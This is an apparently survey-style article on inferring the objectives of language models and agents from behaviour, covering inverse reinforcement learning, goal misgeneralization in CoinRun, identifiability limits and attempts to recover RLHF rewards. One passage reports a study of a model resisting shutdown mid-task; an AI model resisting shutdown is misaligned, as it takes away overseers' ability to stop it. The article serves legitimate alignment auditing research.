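# Inferring the objectives of language models and language-model agents from their behaviour

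## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inferring an objective from behaviour means watching what a system does and working backwards to the goal, or the scoring rule, that would explain it. Economists do something similar when they infer people's preferences from their purchases. Since 2023 researchers have tried it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and on language-model agents, which are language models run in a loop so that they can act and respond to the results. Knowing a system's objective would help people predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.

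A taxi driver's choices illustrate the vocabulary. The driver's *policy* is the rule for picking a turn at each junction. It is usually a probability distribution, since the driver does not always turn the same way at the same junction. A *trajectory* is the junction-by-junction record of a trip. A *reward* is a number attached to each situation or action, higher for a quick, cheap, calm stretch of road and lower for a jam. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward.

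Now suppose a taxi firm cannot write down a formula for a good ride. It shows passengers pairs of routes, asks which they prefer, fits a scoring formula to the answers and trains its drivers to score well. Developers of chat models do much the same in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of replies, fit a reward to the comparisons and train the model to increase that reward. A *KL penalty*, an extra term in training, keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the *baseline model* it started from.

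### The inverse problem

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for the reward function behind an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his version. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of its environment. The observer must use these to work out which reward function the agent is optimising.

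The taxi example comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). The researchers collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described every route by 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and searched for the penalty per item that best explained the routes the drivers chose. The fitted penalties included a fixed 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes made of many short streets. On *held-out behaviour*, meaning trips not used in the fitting, the model's most likely route matched an average of 79% of the distance the driver covered, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

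The fitted costs predict routes fairly well, but this doesn't show that any driver has a figure of 1.4 seconds in mind.

### Three things that go by the name of objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training selects a system for, what its behaviour appears to optimise, and what it optimises internally, if it optimises anything. The *training reward* is the score that training pushed the model to raise. The *inferred objective* is the reward or utility function that best explains recorded behaviour under stated assumptions. The 2019 paper defines its nearest equivalent as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. An *internal goal* is a representation inside the system that causes it to steer towards an outcome. The 2019 paper uses a narrower version,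 in which the system searches through options and scores them against an objective it explicitly represents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a broader one, which also includes learned representations that play a similar role in systems that don't plan explicitly.

An observer can infer an objective for something that has no internal goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle. An observer could say the cap wants to do this, but nothing inside it searches for anything, and the search was done by the person who designed it. For any object, one can write down a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the object in fact does and 0 to everything else, which fits the behaviour perfectly but is useless.

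A video-game experiment shows the difference between these senses of "objective" more clearly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The training reward was for the coin, but the objective that fits the new behaviour is "move right".

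The system also had a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. To tell "reach the wall" from "keep moving right", the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The training reward, the critic and the agent's behaviour therefore suggest three different objectives, namely the coin, the wall and moving right. However, the critic is only a stand-in for an internal goal, because it guides the agent's training but does not choose its moves. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate a learned internal optimiser.

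An observer who saw only the training levels could not have told these answers apart. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls all the rewards that fit what an agent does in training the "training-compatible goal set". In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to test whether behaviour should be attributed to an objective at all. They compare two explanations of a trajectory, one that averages over possible goals and one that averages over fixed rules with no goal behind them. In a small grid world, they tested a policy that reliably walked to the place where the target used to be, and calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere new.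 They concede that the method does not scale well, because a sensible prior over objectives is hard to write down and the sums soon become intractable in a large environment.

### The rule that links reward to action

No method can infer a reward from behaviour without assuming something about how reward produces behaviour. Otherwise, every reward is consistent with any behaviour. A driver who takes the slow road may like the view or may have missed a turning. An observer who assumes that drivers never make mistakes will rule out the correct reward after a single missed turning.

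The usual compromise is the *softmax* or *Boltzmann* rule, under which better options are more likely but worse ones still happen:

P(a) = exp(r(a)/T) / Σ exp(r(b)/T)

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, the sum runs over all options b, and T is the *temperature*, which sets how random the choices are. For example, three routes might have rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Route worth 2 | Route worth 1 | Route worth 0 |
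|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

IRL works through the table from right to left, inferring rewards from counts. If a driver took the best route 665 times in 1,000 and the second-best 245 times, the gap between their rewards divided by the temperature is the natural logarithm of 665/245, or about 1. A driver with twice the reward gaps and twice the temperature would produce the same counts.

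When actions have later consequences, Ramachandran and Amir replace the immediate reward in the formula with the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward rather than exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time.

For comparisons between two things there is the *Bradley–Terry* rule, which is the softmax rule with two options and a temperature of 1:

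P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and A wins 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Conversely, if A wins nine comparisons in ten, its score must be about 2.2 higher than B's.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how RLHF uses this rule to turn human judgements into a reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the same formula to completions from a trained model and from its baseline to estimate the reward behind the trained model, but "preferred" has a different meaning there. In RLHF a person compared the two replies, whereas the method in *The Alignment Auditor* attributes the preference to the model.

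### Families of methods

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and found that it was large. To choose among these rewards, they proposed picking the one that best separates the observed policy from worse policies.

*Maximum-margin* methods develop that idea. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car is in the middle lane or has just hit another. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is tiny. They prove that the result performs nearly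 as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward. They also state that the algorithm need not recover that reward. It can therefore copy a driver well without identifying what the driver wants.

Ziebart and colleagues introduced *maximum-entropy* IRL. Many probability distributions over routes match the average features of the observed trips, and their method picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions. When actions have no random effects, the probability of a whole path then grows exponentially with its total reward. Applying softmax at each junction can give different probabilities. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three routes have equal reward and two of them share their first stretch. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third of the probability, while the junction-by-junction rule gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and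 25% to each of the others.

*Bayesian* IRL, from Ramachandran and Amir, starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and updates it on the observed actions using the softmax rule. The result is a probability distribution over rewards. If several rewards remain plausible given the evidence, the distribution includes them all, whereas a single best fit would give only one.

### What changes when the subject is a language model

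Text generation fits the same framework. In Sun and van der Schaar's account, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. Given "The color of the sky", the model adds "is", then "blue". The environment only appends each token, so the observer knows exactly how it responds, unlike traffic, and is missing only the reward.

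An action can also be larger than a token. People in RLHF usually judge whole replies, so it can make sense to treat each reply as a single action. For an agent, the natural unit is often the *tool call*, an instruction to run some code or search a database. The result of a tool call comes from outside the model, so the environment is no longer fully known. The choice of unit can change the inferred objective. In Ziebart and colleagues' example, the probabilities of equally good routes depended on whether the rule applied to whole paths or to single steps, and the same can happen with replies and tokens.

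Language models are also far easier to observe than drivers. An experimenter can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, with no memory carried over, then change one word and repeat the test. A model with fixed weights also meets the requirement of an unchanging policy, if the situation includes everything in the model's context. When developers publish the weights, the experimenter can compute the exact probability of every token and look inside the model for an internal goal, but many commercial models let the experimenter see only the text they produce.

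The evidence comes in three kinds. The first is *outputs*, the free text a model writes in response to prompts, as in *The Alignment Auditor*. The second is *choices* from a menu set by the experimenter. For example, *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of eight remarks a speaker would make about a friend's cake, given how many stars the speaker thought it deserved. It then fitted a softmax rule with separate weights for being informative, being kind and making a particular impression. Menus give clean data, but a utility function fitted to them can only describe preferences among the options the experimenter included.

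*Action logs* record what an agent did over many steps, and they most resemble the taxi traces. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with sequences. An early step may be worth taking only because of a later one, so the observer has to model what the agent could expect to follow. An agent's log also reflects its *scaffold*, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model.

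Most work that combines IRL with language models aims to train or steer models rather than to find out what they are pursuing. The literature that Sun and van der Schaar review infers rewards for this purpose from human data, such as comparisons, demonstrations and marked answers. They regard RLHF as a form of IRL in which people are the ones observed. *IR$^3$* (2026), which applies IRL to a model already trained with RLHF, describes such after-the-fact auditing as rare. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir made much the same distinction, between learning a reward because the reward is of interest and learning it in order to act well. A developer who wants a helpful chatbot can use any reward that produces one, but someone who wants to know what an existing model is pursuing needs more than a reward that fits its recorded replies, because two rewards that agree on all of those replies may disagree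 on the next.

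## Why do many different objectives fit the same behaviour?

*Identifiability* is the question of whether even unlimited data could single out one objective. When the data is behaviour, it usually could not. A simple example, a corridor with three rooms, shows why.

One-way doors connect three rooms, A, B and C, and a robot starts in A. At each step it can move on or stay put, and points are worth more the sooner it collects them. An observer sees it go from A to B to C every time. Many rewards would explain this, including the three below.

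| Reward | Both doors open | Door from B to C shut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for reaching C | Walks to C | No reason to prefer A or B |
| ½ point for reaching B, ½ for reaching C | Walks to C | Walks to B |
| −½ point for reaching B, 1½ for reaching C | Walks to C | Stays in A |

These rewards lead to different predictions once somebody shuts the second door, but a thousand more walks with the doors open would not help the observer choose between them.

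### Rewards that differ only on paper

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewarding C with ten points instead of one does not change the walk. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The proof applies to agents that act forever. If an agent can end its task, an extra point per step would reward it for taking longer.

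A reward of zero everywhere is also impossible to exclude. Every behaviour is optimal under it, so no experiment can count against it.

*Reward shaping* is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Developers often add small rewards along the way to a distant goal, because this speeds up training. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which additions are safe. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

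R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. The agent gains the potential of a situation when it enters and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole run these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting point, which the agent can't influence, so the best policy stays the same. The 1999 paper also proves that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change apart from rescaling can make a worse policy look optimal.

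The corridor example is simplest with γ = 1. If B has a potential of ½ and the other rooms have zero, the reward "1 point for C" becomes ½ point for entering B and 1 − ½ = ½ point for entering C. This is the second reward in the table. A potential of −½ for B produces the third.

A shut door can separate these rewards because the shaping terms cancel only if the robot leaves B. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if the potential is zero wherever a trip ends. With the door shut, the trip can end in B, while the robot still has its half point. If a shaping term met this condition in every environment, the observer could not reveal it by shutting doors, but it would also never lead to a wrong prediction about an optimal agent.

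An auditor therefore cannot tell from a perfectly trained agent's behaviour whether its developer rewarded only the result or also intermediate steps. Economists knew of this problem before most machine-learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that an observer who knows the environment and the discount factor can determine a softmax agent's reward from its choices up to, essentially, a potential of this kind.

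### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this work to many kinds of data. They assumed that the observer has unlimited data and knows the rule that links reward to behaviour, and asked which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
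|---|---|
| All the optimal choices in every situation | Anything that keeps the same choices optimal, including rescaling and shaping |
| Choice probabilities of a softmax agent with a known temperature | Shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Trajectories of the same softmax agent | The same changes, plus any change in situations the agent cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only changes to the reward for impossible events |
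| Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting point, plus any change in situations the agent cannot reach |

Noise in an agent's choices helps the observer. An agent that always takes the best option shows which option it prefers, but not by how much. A softmax agent sometimes takes worse options, and how often it takes each one reveals how much less the agent values it, as with the taxi driver. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, and real behaviour rarely matches the assumed form exactly.

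Behaviour also gives limited information about rewards in situations the agent never visits. Suppose room A has a side door to a room D, and entering D means giving up C, which is worth one point. If a robot that always does what is best never opens that door, the reward for D could be half a point, zero or minus a million, but not five points, because then the robot would have gone in. A softmax robot would sometimes enter D, so its trajectories would show roughly what D is worth, but they would give no information about a room it cannot reach. For a language model, the equivalent of an unreachable room is a situation that none of the test prompts can lead to.

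Shifting reward between outcomes can leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. For example, a lever might send the robot to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue averages ½, as does 0 for red and 1 for blue, or 5 for red and −4 for blue, so the robot has the same reason to pull the lever in each case. If the lever now leads to the red room nine times in ten, the averages become 0.9, 0.1 and 4.1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the odds in a new environment differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can imply any value for the action. The result requires that the reward can depend on where an action leads. It mostly doesn't apply to plain text generation, but it does apply to agent logs, because a tool call can succeed or fail.

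Much of this ambiguity doesn't matter to a developer who wants to train a good policy for the environment the data came from. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are enough to do this. An auditor needs more information, because they want to know what happens when conditions change.

### Preferences, beliefs and mistakes

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They wrote about humans, but the core of their argument applies to any agent. They split the agent into a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, including all its skill and biases. The observer knows the policy and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. Any reward fits,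 because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy.

A scientist would normally respond by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of planner and reward, and show that some absurd pairs are very simple. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner outputs the policy. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does, as with the bottle cap, and the planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. A third reverses both signs, so the reward is -1 for whatever the policy does and the planner picks the action with the smallest immediate reward.

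They argue that simplicity cannot exclude these pairs. Any planner and reward that together produce the policy amount to a program for it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest such program. Each absurd pair consists of that program plus a few lines, so its length is close to the minimum. The sign reversal also works on a sensible pair, such as a robot that values C and plans well. If the reward is negated and the planner picks the worst option instead of the best, the behaviour is identical and the description is hardly any longer.

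Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than the absurd ones. This is the weaker part of their paper. They point out that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate preferences from errors. But complicated behaviour needs a long program whatever the explanation, and the shortest one might well compute the behaviour from the sensible planner and reward. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, but the sign problem would remain.

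The sign makes no difference to predictions alone, since both versions of the robot act alike in every environment. It matters if somebody improves the planner, because a robot that values C will keep going there, while one that was going there by mistake will stop. A developer who expects the next version of a model to have the same objective and better reasoning would need to know which objective the current model has.

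Armstrong and Mindermann propose to resolve this ambiguity by adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot come from behaviour alone. The softmax rule is one such assumption. It treats mistakes as random, so anyone using it will infer a preference from a mistake that the agent keeps making.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in small text mazes. In one version they left a key in the maze but removed the door it would have opened. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An observer who fitted a softmax reward to these moves would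 probably conclude that the key was worth something to the model. However, the moves also fit two other explanations. The system prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors, so the model may have wrongly treated the key as necessary. It may also have followed a routine common in its training text, in which people who find keys pick them up.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates an agent's belief about its situation, its preferences over outcomes and the mechanism that turns both into an action. A bad move can come from any of the three. An observer who knows one part can sometimes recover another. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent competently pursues many known goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. The model becomes more accurate as the agent manages longer chains of sub-goals. But *Math for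 AI safety* (2026) describes recovering the goal and the model together as impossible even in principle without further assumptions.

Even the shut-door test can leave the robot's objective ambiguous. If the robot still walks to B, it may do so because B is worth half a point or because it doesn't know the door is shut. The observer can't tell which without separately measuring what the robot believes.

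### How much can an observer learn by changing the environment?

Amin and Singh are more optimistic. They accept that the ambiguity of scale and constants, which they call *representational*, is impossible to remove, but argue that removing it is unnecessary. They call the rest *experimental* because it comes from observing the agent in too few environments. An observer who can choose the environments can reduce it.

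They first consider an observer with complete control over where each action leads. The observer finds the agent's most and least preferred states by offering it choices between pairs. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. In the corridor, a robot with a reward only for C would take any chance of C over staying in B, while a robot that gets half a point for either B or C would stay in B unless C was certain. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error the observer will accept.

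Real observers have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in mazes of ten squares by ten, where the observer could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried a standard method on 100 single mazes with various settings, and the best result still had an error of more than 5 points on its worst square. They then let an algorithm choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and report that this was effective. The observer may not need the exact reward. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that a reward will carry over to new environments if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes.

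Language models seem ideal for this approach because an experimenter can write a text environment with almost any rules and rerun it at will. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used reruns to examine why a model resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. The model complied in all 1,000 runs once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. This is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, but the paper does not rule out a mild one and notes that the behaviour was very sensitive to wording.

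That sensitivity is a problem for Amin and Singh's method, which assumes that the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward in every environment. A language model receives its environment and its instructions as text through the same channel, so an edit meant to move a wall may also change what the model is trying to do. Arghal and colleagues list full observability, optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation to new environments among the method's assumptions, and consider the assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection also still applies, because watching an agent in more environments does not necessarily separate its reward from an unknown planner. Reruns are therefore more useful for choosing between a few specific explanations, such as finishing the task and avoiding shutdown, than for recovering a complete reward.

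### When the observer already knows the goal

Knowing an agent's objective may not be enough to predict its decisions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer who knows an agent's goal can infer about its decisions when conditions change. They assume that the agent has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer sees the decisions, the results and the utility, but not the world model.

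The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In effect, there are five equally common types of patient, two of which have a particular blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of those types, and treatment 0 works for only one of them. Each treatment also works for one of the other three types. Overall, treatment 1 succeeds with 60% of patients and treatment 0 with 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1.

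Now suppose all patients start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the level those two types already had. There are no data on how the other three types respond to either treatment at that level. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the observations so far but lead to opposite decisions.

| | Success of treatment 1 | Success of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
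| Observed, without the second drug | 60% | 40% |
| With the second drug, first world model | 80% | 20% |
| With the second drug, second world model | 40% | 80% |

They go on to prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In a case like this one, with a yes-or-no outcome and no further information about the patient, the smallest possible advantage of treatment d over treatment d* is

P_d(z, success) + P_d*(z, failure) − 1

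Here z is the new fixed blood pressure, and P_d(z, success) is the share of all patients in the original data who had that blood pressure and for whom treatment d worked. If the result is above zero, the AI will not choose d*. The formula gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Neither is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Whenever the test can't rule out either treatment, at least two world models fit the data but disagree about which treatment is better.

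The test succeeds when the new condition was already common. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients already had that blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for 80 of them and treatment 0 for 30. At worst, treatment 1 fails for all of the other ten patients and treatment 0 works for all of them, which still leaves treatment 1 ahead by 80 to 40.

Watching the agent in several environments tightens the bounds, which agrees with Amin and Singh. By contrast, if the agent learns that something has changed about a variable but not how, the observer cannot rule anything out, regardless of the earlier data. Partial information falls between these cases. In one variant, the AI moves to an older population, where 90% of patients have high blood pressure instead of 40%. If the AI has that figure, the bounds are −0.55 and −1, which still do not rule out either treatment.

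These bounds are worst cases over every world model that fits, including medically implausible ones. A prediction can be right far more often than the bounds guarantee, and Bellot and colleagues show that some knowledge of the causal structure tightens them. They also show that the bounds loosen if the agent's actual goal is only a stand-in for the utility the observer can see. If the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time when the visible measure indicates health, the bounds loosen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest value possible, and the recorded behaviour places no limit on what the AI will prefer.

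## Can the reward that trained a chat model be recovered from its outputs?

In theory, the reward can be recovered up to an unknown scale and an unknown constant for each prompt. RLHF makes some replies more likely and others less likely. If the training includes a KL penalty and runs to its optimum, the reward can be calculated from the sizes of these changes. In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, researchers have recovered rewards that rank replies roughly as the training reward does. Some of these experiments also produced rewards that classify text well but are far from the training reward.

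### What the change in probabilities reveals

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the average of log(trained probability / baseline probability), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Both averages are over the trained model's own replies.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a polite one (A) and a rude one (B), and the baseline model gives each half the time. If training raises the probability of A to p, the quantity to maximise is

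p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(B) − β[p·log(p/0.5) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/0.5)]

Training has reached the optimum when moving a little more probability from B to A would add as much penalty as reward. At that point

r(A) − r(B) = β[log(p/0.5) − log((1 − p)/0.5)]

If the trained model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, the right-hand side is β(0.47 + 0.92), or 1.39β. The reward gap is therefore 0.14 if β is 0.1 and 1.39 if β is 1. As with the taxi driver's temperature, an observer who doesn't know β cannot tell how large the gap is.

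The argument works for any number of replies. At the optimum, no shift of probability between two replies can improve the total, so the reward minus β times the log ratio must be the same for every reply to a prompt. For a prompt x and a reply y,

r(x, y) = β·log(trained probability of y / baseline probability of y) + c(x)

The constant c(x) is unknown. If a developer added five points to the reward for every reply to a cooking question, the trained model would be the same, so we cannot tell from its replies whether the training reward scored cooking answers higher than chemistry answers. Because a whole reply counts as a single action here, reward shaping adds no ambiguity beyond this constant.

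The relation holds only if training penalised distance from this particular baseline and reached its optimum, and applying the formula does not test whether it did. The formula produces a "reward" even for two unrelated language models, because any two models have a ratio of probabilities for every reply. That reward is one that would have turned the first model into the second. Rewards are also hard to estimate for replies the baseline almost never writes, because a few thousand samples may not show whether training made such a reply ten times or a thousand times as likely.

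### Guessing which model wrote a reply

When both sets of weights are public, an observer can compute the ratio directly by adding up the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens under each model. But this gives only one number per reply and doesn't show what in the reply raised it. The method also can't be used on a model that returns only text. Researchers therefore usually fit a separate reward function to samples.

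Fitting the reward is like guessing which of two replies to the same prompt came from the trained model and which came from the baseline. In the example above, the trained model writes A and the baseline writes B in 40% of draws (0.8 × 0.5), and the reverse happens in 10% (0.2 × 0.5). In the other 50%, the replies are the same. So when they differ, A comes from the trained model four times in five. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, these four-to-one odds mean that the reward gap divided by β is log 4, or 1.39.

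One in five of the differing pairs favours the other reply over A, even though A has the higher reward and the training was perfect. These pairs aren't errors, and without them the fitted reward gap would be infinite. They also limit accuracy to 80% when the replies differ, even with a perfect reward. A pairwise accuracy of 75% is therefore not, by itself, a sign of a bad fit.

### A toxicity reward in two small models

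In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) made an early attempt to recover a training reward from a model's outputs. They started with two open research models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that already had some training on helpful and harmless conversations. They used RLHF to make both less toxic. The reward came from a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not.

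To recover the reward, they added an output layer to a language model so that it returned a single score, and fitted it with a version of maximum-margin IRL. Each step compares a non-toxic text with a toxic one. The loss is −x if the non-toxic text scores higher by x, and 2x if the toxic text scores higher by x. Because the loss keeps falling as the non-toxic text's lead grows, the size of a fitted gap depends on how long the fitting runs and is not an estimate of the gap in the training reward.

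The rewards inferred from the 70M and 410M models classify texts as toxic or non-toxic with headline accuracies of 84% and 88.5%, but the paper's more detailed error analysis gives lower figures. The 70M model's reward correctly classified 50% of toxic test sentences and 99.2% of non-toxic ones, an average of about 75% across the two classes. The 410M model's reward correctly classified 95.2% of toxic sentences and 74% of non-toxic ones, an average of about 85%.

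Agreement with the training reward is the more relevant measure, and it was even lower. For the 410M model, the inferred reward and the RoBERTa classifier classified 72% of test sentences the same way. Labelling every sentence non-toxic would have matched the classifier on 64%. In the 2024 version of the paper, the correlation between the 70M model's inferred and true rewards also stayed low and unstable over 30 rounds of fitting, even as accuracy generally rose. Joselowitz and colleagues concluded that correlation is not enough to judge an inferred reward. A simpler reading is that the inferred reward could distinguish toxic from non-toxic sentences but did not reproduce how the training reward scores toxicity.

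The paper is also unclear about which texts were used to fit the reward model. It describes the method as using pairs of outputs from the models before and after RLHF, but it describes the experiments as using 1,500 labelled Jigsaw sentences, half of them toxic. If the labelled sentences were used, the procedure amounts to training an ordinary toxicity classifier. The classifier could have reached a high accuracy whatever reward had trained the Pythia models, so its accuracy would show little about whether that reward can be recovered from outputs.

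One result suggests that the trained models did matter. Joselowitz and colleagues repeated the procedure after a poor round of RLHF, which had left toxicity almost unchanged. The reward they recovered at 70M classified every test sentence as non-toxic, and the one at 410M identified only 18.4% of the toxic sentences. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy was 50% at 70M and 58% at 410M, which is at or near chance. The 70M reward gave a score of about 425 to both a courteous note about Wikipedia's deletion rules and a string of insults. The labelled sentences would have been the same after good and poor RLHF, so the fit must have depended on the trained models, perhaps through their weights. The log-ratio relation also predicts this failure. If training leaves the probabilities unchanged, every ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so there is no reward to recover.

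The paper presents 60 differing reward models as evidence that many rewards explain the same behaviour. However, these are snapshots of the fitting process, one from each pass through the data, and they may differ only because the fitting had not settled. In the 2024 version, the accuracy of the 70M rewards ranged from below 30% to above 80% across runs with identical settings. This shows that the method is unreliable, but a reward with 30% accuracy does not explain the data as well as one with 80%. To demonstrate non-identifiability, the paper would need rewards that fit the data equally well but disagree elsewhere.

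The individual scores show more clearly what the inferred rewards missed. When Joselowitz and colleagues paraphrased the note about deletion rules, the true reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, while the reward inferred from the 70M model fell from 14.29 to 6.62. When they removed an insult from the end of another comment, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the inferred reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

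Finally, they trained the original models again, this time on the inferred rewards. The 2024 version gives the share of prompts that led to toxic text:

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the true reward | RLHF with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 410M | 23.7% | 23.5% | 24.7% |

In the 70M-parameter model, training with the inferred reward reduced toxicity slightly more than training with the true reward. In the 410M model, neither reward made much difference on these prompts, so we can learn little from comparing them. Even the 70M result is weak evidence that the true reward was recovered, because training with any reasonable toxicity classifier as the reward should reduce toxicity.

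### Concentrating on the difficult pairs

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same group, introduces failure-aware IRL, which gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the inferred reward misranks or scores almost equally. This time the data clearly came from the models. For each of four small models, with between 135 million and 410 million parameters, the group collected 20,000 pairs of completions, each with one from before and one from after training against a public toxicity classifier. They always treated the later completion as the preferred one.

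The inferred reward is the sum of two parts. The first is fitted to all pairs and the second only to the failures, for which the method requires a larger gap between the two scores or a more decisive preference. The failures are mostly clear mistakes early in the fitting and subtler ones later. One version uses human or automatic toxicity labels to help identify the failures. A label-free version counts a pair as a failure if the gap between its scores is too small or has the wrong sign.

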